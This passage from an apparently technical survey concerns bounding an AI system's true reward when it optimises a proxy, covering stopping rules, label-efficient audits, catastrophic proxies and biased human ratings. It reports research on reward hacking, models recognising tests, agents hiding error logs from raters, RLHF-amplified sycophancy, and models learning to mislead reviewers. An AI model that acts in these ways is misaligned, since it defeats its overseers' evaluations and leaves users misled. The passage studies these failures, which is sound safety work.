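Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, limit optimisation differently. Their method requires an upper limit θ on the angle, in the space of visit counts, between the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and the direction in which the true reward does. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

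Optimisation first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, for instance when the probability of some action falls to zero, and has to change direction. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the policy is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest rate. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further away, so the true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ ≥ sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step with

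[J(πᵢ₊₁, R̂) − J(πᵢ, R̂)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖

where η stands for a policy's visit counts and ‖R̂‖ for the proxy's fastest possible rate of increase. With θ = 10°, optimisation can continue until the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17% of its maximum. With θ = 30° it has to stop at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, where they knew the true reward and so the angle. Ordinary optimisation first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall. If θ is too small, the rule may be no better than unlimited optimisation.

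In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. A colonial government that pays for dead snakes has a good proxy until people start to farm snakes, but after that it isn't even roughly right. A limit on the angle assumes that this won't happen. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas people usually judge a proxy on ordinary behaviour. Two rewards can therefore look close on ordinary behaviour and still have a large angle between them. The author accepted that many failures are like this and that the numbers the method needs are hard to estimate.

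In the three-reply example, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.85 when each reply is weighted by how often the original model produces it. With equal weights, the angle is 97°, so the stopping rule wouldn't allow any optimisation. The theorem is sound, but the objection is correct that developers can't use good agreement on familiar outputs to bound the angle.

### What developers need to know about the reference policy

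The reference excess and the correlation r are easier to estimate than the angle, because both are averages over the reference policy's outputs. Experts can label a sample of these outputs before optimisation begins. The next section discusses how much such a sample can establish. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a reward model's mean squared error on these outputs is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. The error has to be measured against the true reward, so close agreement with flawed human ratings isn't enough.

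Rare outputs can greatly affect both the reference excess and the correlation. In the three-reply example, the proxy is exactly right about the two common replies. If the experts' sample missed the rare one, they would estimate a reference excess of zero and a correlation of 1, and conclude that unlimited optimisation was safe.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or from expensive expert judgements. Those judgements would have to cover behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces.

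All these methods also depend on how good the reference policy is. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a policy with k = 10 can solve it at most once in 100. Reaching a 90% success rate would require k to be at least 900, and the floor would then be useful only if the reference excess were well below 0.001. In the pandemic simulator, the best result under any of the penalties was −10.24, not far above the reference policy's −12.26, while training on the true reward gave −2.65.

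A policy that stays close to a strong reference policy can't be much worse than the best possible policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is within ε standard deviations of the best possible policy, the new policy's regret is at most ε minus the guaranteed gain. Developers who start with a weak policy can improve it in stages, using each certified policy as the reference for the next. They would need new labels at every stage to measure the excess under the new reference policy.

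## What tests on a sample can and cannot establish

The simplest use of expert labels is to audit one fixed policy. The developers draw outputs at random from the policy, experts establish each one's true reward, and the developers average the proxy's error, R̂ − R, over the sample. (Experts make mistakes too, but suppose for now that their labels are exact.) They then subtract an upper confidence limit on that average from the average proxy score:

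J(π, R) ≥ J(π, R̂) − upper limit on E_π[R̂ − R]

Suppose the clinic's reward model gives 100,000 answers an average score of 0.80, and experts label 400 of them. On those 400, the reward model's scores are too high by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.01, so the 95% upper limit on the average overstatement is about 0.046, and the lower bound on the average true reward is 0.754. Answers scored too low offset answers scored too high in this average, which is acceptable here because the policy is fixed and no optimiser can shift it towards the overrated answers.

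The clinic could also ignore the reward model and average the 400 labels. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, this gives a lower limit of 0.745. The clinic would need 900 labels to get 0.754 from labels alone.

These limits assume that the average error is roughly normally distributed, which fails when overstatements are rare and large. In the three-reply example, a sample of 100 misses the rare, overrated reply 13% of the time, and the formula then subtracts nothing. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption and uses only the error's range, −1 to 1, but with 400 labels it adds 0.12 to the average error instead of 0.016. Methods that adapt to the observed variance usually do better.

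### When a proxy saves labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this calculation into a general statistical method. The estimate is the average proxy score on a large sample minus the average error on a small labelled one. It is right on average however bad the proxy is, because the labels measure the proxy's bias and the subtraction removes it. With m proxy scores and n labels, its variance is

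Var(R̂)/m + Var(R̂ − R)/n

The average of the n labels alone has variance Var(R)/n. So if m is very large, the proxy helps exactly when its error has lower variance than the true reward.

A pass/fail judge might give the wrong verdict on 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. If half of all outputs are good, the judge's error has a variance of 0.10 and the true reward has a variance of 0.25, so using the judge cuts the number of labels needed by 60%. If 90% of outputs are good, the variances are 0.094 and 0.090, and the developers would need slightly fewer labels if they ignored the judge. To reduce the number of labels, the judge's error rate has to be below 25% in the first case and just under 10% in the second, so the judge has to be more accurate when the policy is better.

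Developers can protect themselves from a weak judge by giving its scores a weight λ between 0 and 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. In practice, people estimate the best weight from the same labels, and according to the standard theory this never does worse than using labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this is true only for large samples. With normally distributed data and n labels, the judge's scores improve the estimate only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102. They also found that using the same labels for the weight and the estimate tends to make confidence intervals too narrow, which is a serious fault when the interval is used to set a lower bound. Splitting the labels into halves, and using each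 half to set the weight for the other, corrects this but raises the required correlation to 0.14 for 102 labels.

The number of expert labels a judge can save depends on its correlation ρ with the true reward. With the best weight on the judge's scores, each expert label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without the judge, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if a pass/fail judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it judges, no unbiased method can save more than half. On two standard benchmarks, they found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer who has just trained the best model available therefore can't expect a judge to replace most of the expert labels.

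Without correction, such a judge can rank models in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues consider a yes/no task on which several models are right wherever the judge is right, and sometimes also where it is wrong. Each correct answer where the judge is wrong counts as a disagreement and lowers the model's score, so the best model scores lowest. High agreement with the truth doesn't rule out bias either. A judge that is right on 90% of outputs may overstate the pass rate by 10 percentage points, if all its mistakes are false acceptances.

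### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, model the judge's mistakes explicitly. They want to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, α. Experts label a small sample, which gives estimates of how often the judge flags bad outputs (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). If the true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would flag a share

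α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

of all outputs. The developers certify the model only if the judge flags clearly fewer than this in a large sample. The margin allows for chance in both samples.

Suppose the clinic wants a failure rate below 10%. Experts label 500 answers, 50 of them bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Then α′ is 13.5%. With 10,000 further answers labeled only by the judge, Feng and colleagues' formula lowers the threshold to 11.7%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 7.9%. Using the 500 expert labels alone, the clinic could certify at a measured failure rate of 7.8%, so the judge hardly helps. If the clinic knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could certify at 9.3%. Nearly all the margin comes from estimating those rates from so few expert labels, and judging more answers can't reduce that part.

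Feng and colleagues call this the "oracle gap" and find it in all the practical methods they tested. Their method also has less statistical power than versions of prediction-powered inference, but developers can use it to identify which kind of error makes a judge unsuitable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) present related corrections. All these methods assume that the labelled outputs and the judged ones come from the same source.

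### Three thousand clean outputs

Suppose experts check 3,000 of a policy's outputs and find that the proxy overstates the reward for none of them. If the true frequency of overstatement were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at p = 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper confidence limit on p. For a reward between 0 and 1, the 95% lower bound on the policy's average true reward is its average proxy score minus 0.001.

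The same sample gives almost no protection against a search. Best-of-1,000 can make an output up to 1,000 times as likely, and 1,000 × 0.1% is 100%. An exact calculation is only a little kinder. If overrated replies make up 0.1% of the original policy's outputs and always score highest, best-of-N returns one whenever it draws one:

| N | Highest chance of an overrated reply after 3,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed to limit that chance to 1% |
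|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 10 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 300,000 |

It takes less work for experts to label the outputs that best-of-1,000 returns. If they find no overstatement in 3,000 of these outputs, that limits the policy's rate of overstatement to 0.1%. Generating the outputs takes three million draws, but the experts do no more work than before.

Each further round of optimisation produces a new policy and needs a new sample. If developers also use the labels to retrain the reward model or choose among policies, those labels no longer give an independent test, because the developers have selected for doing well on them. Repeated audits also need a stricter standard. If their errors are independent, ten audits at 95% confidence could have as much as a 40% chance of producing at least one false certificate. Limiting each audit to a 0.5% chance of a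 false certificate keeps the total below 5%, but each audit then needs about 5,300 clean outputs to establish the same 0.1% limit.

### Models that recognise tests

An audit also has to cover the situations in which people will use the system. A policy can respond differently to test prompts and real ones, in which case a sample of test prompts gives a lower bound only on the true reward of its behaviour in tests.

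Current models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which from real use (333). They measured success by the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest model tested did best, and developers have since released stronger ones.

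The scores partly reflect style. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and who wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. Li and colleagues also asked models about tests directly, so the results show what models can recognise when prompted, but a model may not raise the question itself or act on the answer.

Other evidence suggests that some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% over training. They also cite experiments in which altering internal features linked to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested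 too often.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by having experts label a random sample of real conversations, chosen after the conversations have taken place. The model's behaviour then cannot depend on which ones experts will read. But the resulting lower bound is for past behaviour, so any harm has already occurred. It applies to future behaviour only if the policy and the mix of requests stay the same.

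### Why no sample proves the ordering

All these audits concern averages or frequencies. The pointwise ordering R̂ ≤ R is a claim about every output, so one counterexample refutes it. No finite sample proves it without further assumptions, because an unchecked output could have a true reward below its proxy score. Checking every possible output would settle the question, as would enough labels combined with a known limit on how fast both rewards can change.

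Cross and colleagues' paper, the source of the railway junction example, examines how large the damage in the unchecked part can be. Their *optimiser* takes a target reward, a starting distribution over states of the world and a level of optimising power k. At k = 0 it leaves the distribution unchanged. As k rises, the expected target reward never falls, and as k grows without limit, the probability concentrates on states where the target reward is close to its highest value. One such optimiser multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k · R̂) and rescales, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does when k = 1/τ.

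A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, unlimited optimisation ends with an expected true reward of at most η. It is simply *catastrophic* if η is the lowest true reward of any state. A proxy that leads to such low rewards under only some optimisers is neither.

#### Finitely many states

Suppose the developers know that the proxy differs from the true reward on at most a share β of the states. If the states aren't all equally good and none has a true reward of 1, the top of the scale, a catastrophic proxy exists as soon as β allows a single error. Such a proxy gives the worst state a score of 1 and scores every other state correctly. The worst state is then its only maximum, so every optimiser ends there. With 20 two-way switches there are about a million states, so ruling out such a proxy would require β to be below about one in a million, which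 allows no errors at all.

If a proxy leaves any perfect state at 1, an optimiser may settle there, so by definition the proxy isn't catastrophic. A catastrophic proxy therefore has to lower the score of every perfect state and raise that of a worst one. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, it needs at least 100 errors, so β must be at least 10% (provided the true reward takes at least three different values). A single error can still do harm if it makes the worst state tie with the 99 perfect ones at the top. The exponential optimiser, starting from equal probabilities, then ends at the worst state 1% of the time, and an optimiser that breaks ties differently could end there every time.

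#### Continuous states

When states are points in a cube and both rewards are continuous, a test can measure how large the proxy's errors are as well as how often they occur. Suppose the developers draw states from any probability density and establish that the proxy is wrong by more than α with probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that, for every true reward and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

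The proof constructs the proxy by adding a spike to the true reward at a worst state, where the proxy rises to 1. The spike is thin enough that a random test lands on it with probability below β. The full construction also makes small changes elsewhere so that the top of the spike is the proxy's only maximum.

When the space has many dimensions, random tests can miss even a wide spike. In ten dimensions, a spike half as wide as the space in every direction fills 0.5¹⁰, or just under 0.1%, of the volume. If the tests are sampled uniformly, 3,000 of them have about a 5% chance of all missing it.

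#### All the right attributes

Cross and colleagues consider proxies that, unlike those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, omit nothing people value. Both the true reward and the proxy increase with each of several attributes, but they may trade the attributes off at different rates. The proxy's optimum is then on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Conversely, for any point on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct an increasing proxy that has its only maximum there. An η-catastrophic proxy of this kind therefore exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true reward of η or less.

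Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals, m, and customer satisfaction, s. To put numbers on it, suppose the true reward is m + 2s, neither attribute can be negative, and m² + s² can't exceed 1. The highest possible true reward is 2.24. A system that maximises 10m + s serves many meals to unhappy customers and gets a true reward of 1.19.

### What the ordering would exclude

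The spike works by giving a worthless state a high score, which a pointwise lower bound can't do. If R̂ ≤ R everywhere, the expected true reward is at least the expected proxy reward at every level of optimising power. The expected proxy reward approaches max R̂ as that power grows, so the expected true reward is at least max R̂ in the limit, and the proxy can't be η-catastrophic for any η below max R̂. If the proxy overstates the true reward by at most M anywhere, this lower bound becomes max R̂ − M.

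In the restaurant, m + 0.1s ranks all states exactly as 10m + s does, but it never exceeds the true reward. Its maximum of 1.005 is therefore a valid lower bound on the 1.19 that the restaurant actually gets. The rescaled proxy leads to the same poor choice, but the owner can see from its low score that the result may be poor. The guarantee is stronger on the continuous model's scale. Cross and colleagues require both rewards to reach 1 somewhere, so a proxy that never exceeded the true reward could reach 1 only at a perfect state. A developer can't count on getting this guarantee by taking a proxy that never exceeds the true reward and scaling it up until its maximum is 1, because the scaling will usually push some scores above the true reward.

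Any test that proves R̂ ≤ R must reject every proxy with a spike, however small the region involved, because a spike violates that inequality. The continuous theorem shows that no limit on the frequency of errors is enough to do this. Testing only for overstatements is more relevant, but it doesn't make a random sample more likely to land on the spike.

Checking a particular choice is much easier. In the railway example, anyone who asks which state the agent intends to reach finds the crash at once. Such a check works when people can inspect a plan before the agent carries it out and judge its consequences correctly.

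The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they do not establish how often training would produce one. They describe their own spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating the probability would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. An obvious candidate gives simpler functions more weight, but Cross and colleagues point out that the estimate could then be almost anything, depending on the programming language used to define simplicity.

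### Low training error and high regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same gap for reward models in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call it *error–regret mismatch* when a reward model has low average error on its training data but the policy that maximises it has high regret. They call training data *safe* if this can't happen for any reward model whose average error on that data is at most ε.

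If the data gives every state–action pair a positive probability, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees that optimizing it leads to low regret. But the largest error the theorem allows is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair. If that probability is one in a million, and the developers want a regret below 10% of the range between the best and worst policies, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. This requirement provably can't be relaxed by more than a factor of about 1.4.

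For a fixed error bound ε, the data is unsafe whenever some bad policy visits only state–action pairs that together make up less than a fraction ε of the data. A reward model can give those pairs the highest reward and be right about all the others. Its average error is then below ε, but the bad policy maximises the learned reward. If at least 1/ε bad policies (100 for an error of 1%) have no pairs in common, no training data is safe, because they can't all have a share of the data above ε.

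Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots may meet this condition, since a harmful answer can be written in many styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain few harmful answers in such a style, so overrating them hardly affects the average error.

A similar result holds when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, if the data gives the worst policy a low enough probability. The reward model in that proof can assign rewards large enough to outweigh the penalty. This is consistent with the bounds for policies that stay close to a known one. Those bounds require a limit on how far the policy has actually moved, and a fixed penalty strength doesn't guarantee one.

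These worst-case results treat training as a black box and count data as unsafe if any bad reward model fits it, even one that no real training method would produce. They also concern errors on the training data. An audit of the optimised chatbot's own answers would find the emoji replies immediately if the chatbot gave them often.

### Limits on what feedback can teach

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a lower limit on the loss that remains after n comparisons. Suppose there are two possible true rewards, which differ only on a hard set of prompts that makes up a share α of the total. Comparisons on the other prompts reveal nothing, and those on the hard prompts lean one way or the other by ε. For any learning method, the expected loss under the less favourable true reward is at least

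(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

Here γ is the loss from choosing the wrong policy of the two, averaged over all prompts. If 1% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, κ is 0.081 and γ is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is then at most 0.0011 after 1,000 comparisons and below a millionth after 10,000. The theorem shows that learning takes many comparisons, which is a much weaker conclusion than the "finite sample impossibility" Gaikwad calls it.

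Gaikwad's setup also has a flaw. It describes the feedback on hard prompts as misleading in one of the two worlds, so that raters there tend to prefer the worse reply. But which reply is better also changes between the worlds, so the two changes cancel and raters would give the same answers in both. No number of comparisons could then tell the worlds apart. The proof instead assumes that the answers differ, which makes the feedback noisy but informative. The stronger claim, that more data can't correct a consistent bias, is true if the feedback is as Gaikwad describes it, but the cause is the raters' bias rather than the sample size.

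In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare it with two baselines. The first is the best policy someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. The second is an agent that skilfully maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and does little harm, but a highly capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two baselines.

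To reach V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an unrelated goal, and the KL divergence is between two coin tosses that succeed with probabilities V† and v. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

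With V† = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far more. For an agent that maintains an electricity company's software, they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that a proxy might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by allowing known groups of outcomes that share the same reward, with p becoming the probability of reaching a group. They argue that p stays tiny, but their argument depends on assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. A broad group such as "the grid runs normally" might contain some outcome that a capable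 agent could reach half the time in any environment. With p = 0.5, the requirement falls to 8 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the practical question of whether a proxy can recognise broad classes of safe outcomes.

The result also applies to lower bounds. If a proxy never exceeds the true reward and its maximum gives a floor of V†, the true value is at least V†, so the proxy must contain at least as much information as the result requires for that value. Someone can write down a low floor without knowing anything about the true reward, but under these assumptions a high floor requires a lot of information about it.

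Limited optimisation needs much less information. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that an agent can optimise gently enough to do better than the best uninformed policy. Their proof requires that some of the policies that look equally good without information turn out better than others.

### Searching for overstatements

Random samples are inefficient at finding rare errors. If a policy produces a reply that the proxy overrates once in a million outputs, experts need to check about three million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Developers can instead generate ten million outputs and have experts check only the hundred that the proxy ranks highest. If the overrated reply outscores everything else, that hundred will include about ten copies of it.

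Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) develop a theory of this kind of search in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They mainly study simulators, which learning agents exploit much as they exploit reward models. They train a simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy with the largest error in the simulator's estimate of its value. They prove that the adversary's task is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. In experiments on control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for the agent's choices. They propose the same approach for reward hacking.

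For a lower bound, the adversary needs to look only for policies whose value the proxy overstates, so it should maximise J(π, R̂ − R). The proxy gives a floor for every policy only if this maximum is at most zero. If developers could prove that the largest overstatement their search found, e, was within δ of the maximum, every policy π would have a true value of at least J(π, R̂) − e − δ.

Nobody has such a δ for language models. The adversary's reward includes the true reward, so each step of the search requires an expert label or a second network that predicts the error, and that network will also make errors. The search may also stop at a local maximum. Kwa and colleagues searched two reward models and found nothing extreme enough to exploit, although reward hacking is common with such models.

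If a search finds outputs that the proxy scores above their true reward, the proxy is not a lower bound, and those outputs can be used to repair the reward model. They can't show how common such overstatements are, because the search was designed to find them. A search that finds none is evidence against errors that similar methods could find with similar computing power. Training may use a stronger optimiser and find errors the search missed, so developers still need a labelled random sample of outputs from the policy they deploy.

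## When human ratings overstate the true reward

The audits in the previous section assumed that experts' labels were exact. In practice, the labels are human ratings, written H(x, y) here, and developers usually train the reward model on human judgements too. A lower bound that rests on ratings needs two links:

R̂ ≤ H and H ≤ R

The first link holds if the reward model never scores an output above what raters would give it. The second holds if raters never give an output more than it deserves. On average, the proxy's overstatement is the sum of two errors:

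J(π, R̂) − J(π, R) = E_π[R̂ − H] + E_π[H − R]

Collecting more ratings helps developers measure and reduce only the first error. In the clinic's audit, the reward model's average score was 0.80, and 400 ratings gave a lower bound of 0.754. If the raters overrate answers by 0.1 on average, 0.754 is a lower bound on the average rating, and the lower bound on true quality is only 0.654. With 40,000 ratings, these bounds would rise to 0.768 and 0.668, but they would still differ by 0.1. A reward model that scored answers 0.1 below their ratings would offset the raters' error, but the clinic can't tell from the ratings alone how much to subtract.

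*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, when the number of comparisons is unlimited. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the agreeing reply a reward 0.41 higher, and more comparisons only make this figure more precise. Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify this mild preference. If the original model agrees half the time and the KL penalty has strength τ = 0.1, the optimised model agrees 98% of the time.

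Shapira and colleagues tested how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not raters, so it can't show whether the error came from the human ratings or from how the reward models learned from them.

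They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying this penalty requires a program that detects agreement reliably, and an optimiser might exploit that program's mistakes. Even a perfect penalty would only stop the model from becoming more sycophantic than it was before training, so it wouldn't give a lower bound on the model's true reward.

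### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also give high ratings because they can't see everything a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an agent that passes through a sequence of states s with a true total reward G(s). The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and has a belief B about which sequences could have produced it. The rating is the average reward under that belief:

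G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over all the sequences s′ that the rater considers possible. If raters choose between observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs exactly, apart from a constant. The first link is then as good as it can be, and any remaining error is in the second. Lang and colleagues divide that error in two:

- overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
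- underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

E⁺ is the excess from earlier sections, with the rating in place of the proxy. Writing J_obs for a policy's average rating, J for its true value, and Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for its average errors gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

Their main theorem compares the truly best policy with the policy that gets the best ratings. It assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that the top-rated policy isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy isn't top-rated. The top-rated policy then has a higher average rating and a lower true value than the truly best one, so both sides of the equation are larger for it. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call more overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call less underestimation *overjustification*, because the system gives up true value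 to make its good work visible. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds that the shift in the raters' error has to be large enough to offset the loss in true value.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can go on to install CUDA, a software package. The total reward is 11 if the installation works and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers. A failed installation is worth −4 if the error appears in the log, and −5 if the agent hides the error message. (Lang and colleagues leave the penalty for hiding open, and it is 1 here.) A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean either that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. A rater who thinks these equally likely gives such a log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If the installation works half the time, the policies compare as follows:

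| Policy | True value | Rating if the rater suspects hiding at 50% | Rating at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training on the ratings teaches the agent to hide errors when the rater's suspicion is 50%, and to log them once it exceeds 83%. But suspicion is harmful when the installation rarely works. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop, which has a true value of 1, while installing with honest logs is worth −2.5. A rater with 90% suspicion rates stopping at −4.4, so the agent attempts the installation.

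Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what simulated raters saw and believed. This produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden a failure, so the algorithm couldn't infer from the ratings how much reward each case deserved. Real developers would also have to find out what their raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simpler measure for some cases, showing the reward model only what the rater saw. This makes the reward model match the rater more closely but doesn't correct the rater's mistakes.

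Even people who see everything can give ratings that are too high. *RLHS* (2025) studies people who mispredict what will happen after they follow an AI system's advice. For example, a patient may rate a confident answer highly and discover weeks later that the treatment didn't work.

### Do people accept more wrong answers after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human raters. The study trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model learned from either a general reward model trained on public comparisons or one trained on ratings of similar arguments. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, which imitated how raters checked code.

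Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They judged 250 questions per task and earned more for correct judgements. Training raised their approval rates by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted more of the wrong answers:

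| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

A change of this size would invalidate a certificate that uses the raters' false acceptance rate from before training. Suppose raters approve 80% of a trained model's answers. By the earlier formula for unsound checkers, a false acceptance rate of 46.7% guarantees that at least 62% of the answers are right, but a rate of 70.2% guarantees only 33%.

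However, the training setup had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models for question answering weren't given the passage, so they couldn't distinguish a right answer from a plausible one. The question-answering model was given only the beginning of each passage, and in about 86–88% of cases that part lacked the information it needed. Chandna and colleagues reran training with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

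In a response printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that developers with less computing power often cut inputs short. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. Some raters do work this way, but the experiment therefore tests training in which neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. The human results still show that such training can produce more convincing wrong answers, but not how often ordinary training does so. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

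Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has caused problems in products trained on users' own feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings favour agreement more than independent raters' do, because a user who holds a false belief also judges the reply.

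Later experiments have rewarded persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief, and found that training for persuasion can make models substantially more persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small models only on how far they shifted a simulated listener's belief. In one test, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Simulated listeners may be easier to fool than people, and most developers don't reward belief change alone. But if raters believe invented claims, rewarding their approval also gives models an incentive to invent them.

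Raters could in principle learn to distrust a system that is often wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 hard two-option questions and then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to trust always-right assistants 67% of the time and always-wrong assistants 21% of the time. Without this feedback, always-wrong assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and always-right assistants 38% of the time.

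These participants were deciding their own answers, not rating a model's. But raters rarely learn whether a rating was correct, so they are in a similar position to the group without feedback. Developers could mix in questions with known answers and tell raters immediately how they did. These questions would also directly measure H − R, but only for the kinds of question whose answers someone already knows.

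### Rating rules that err low

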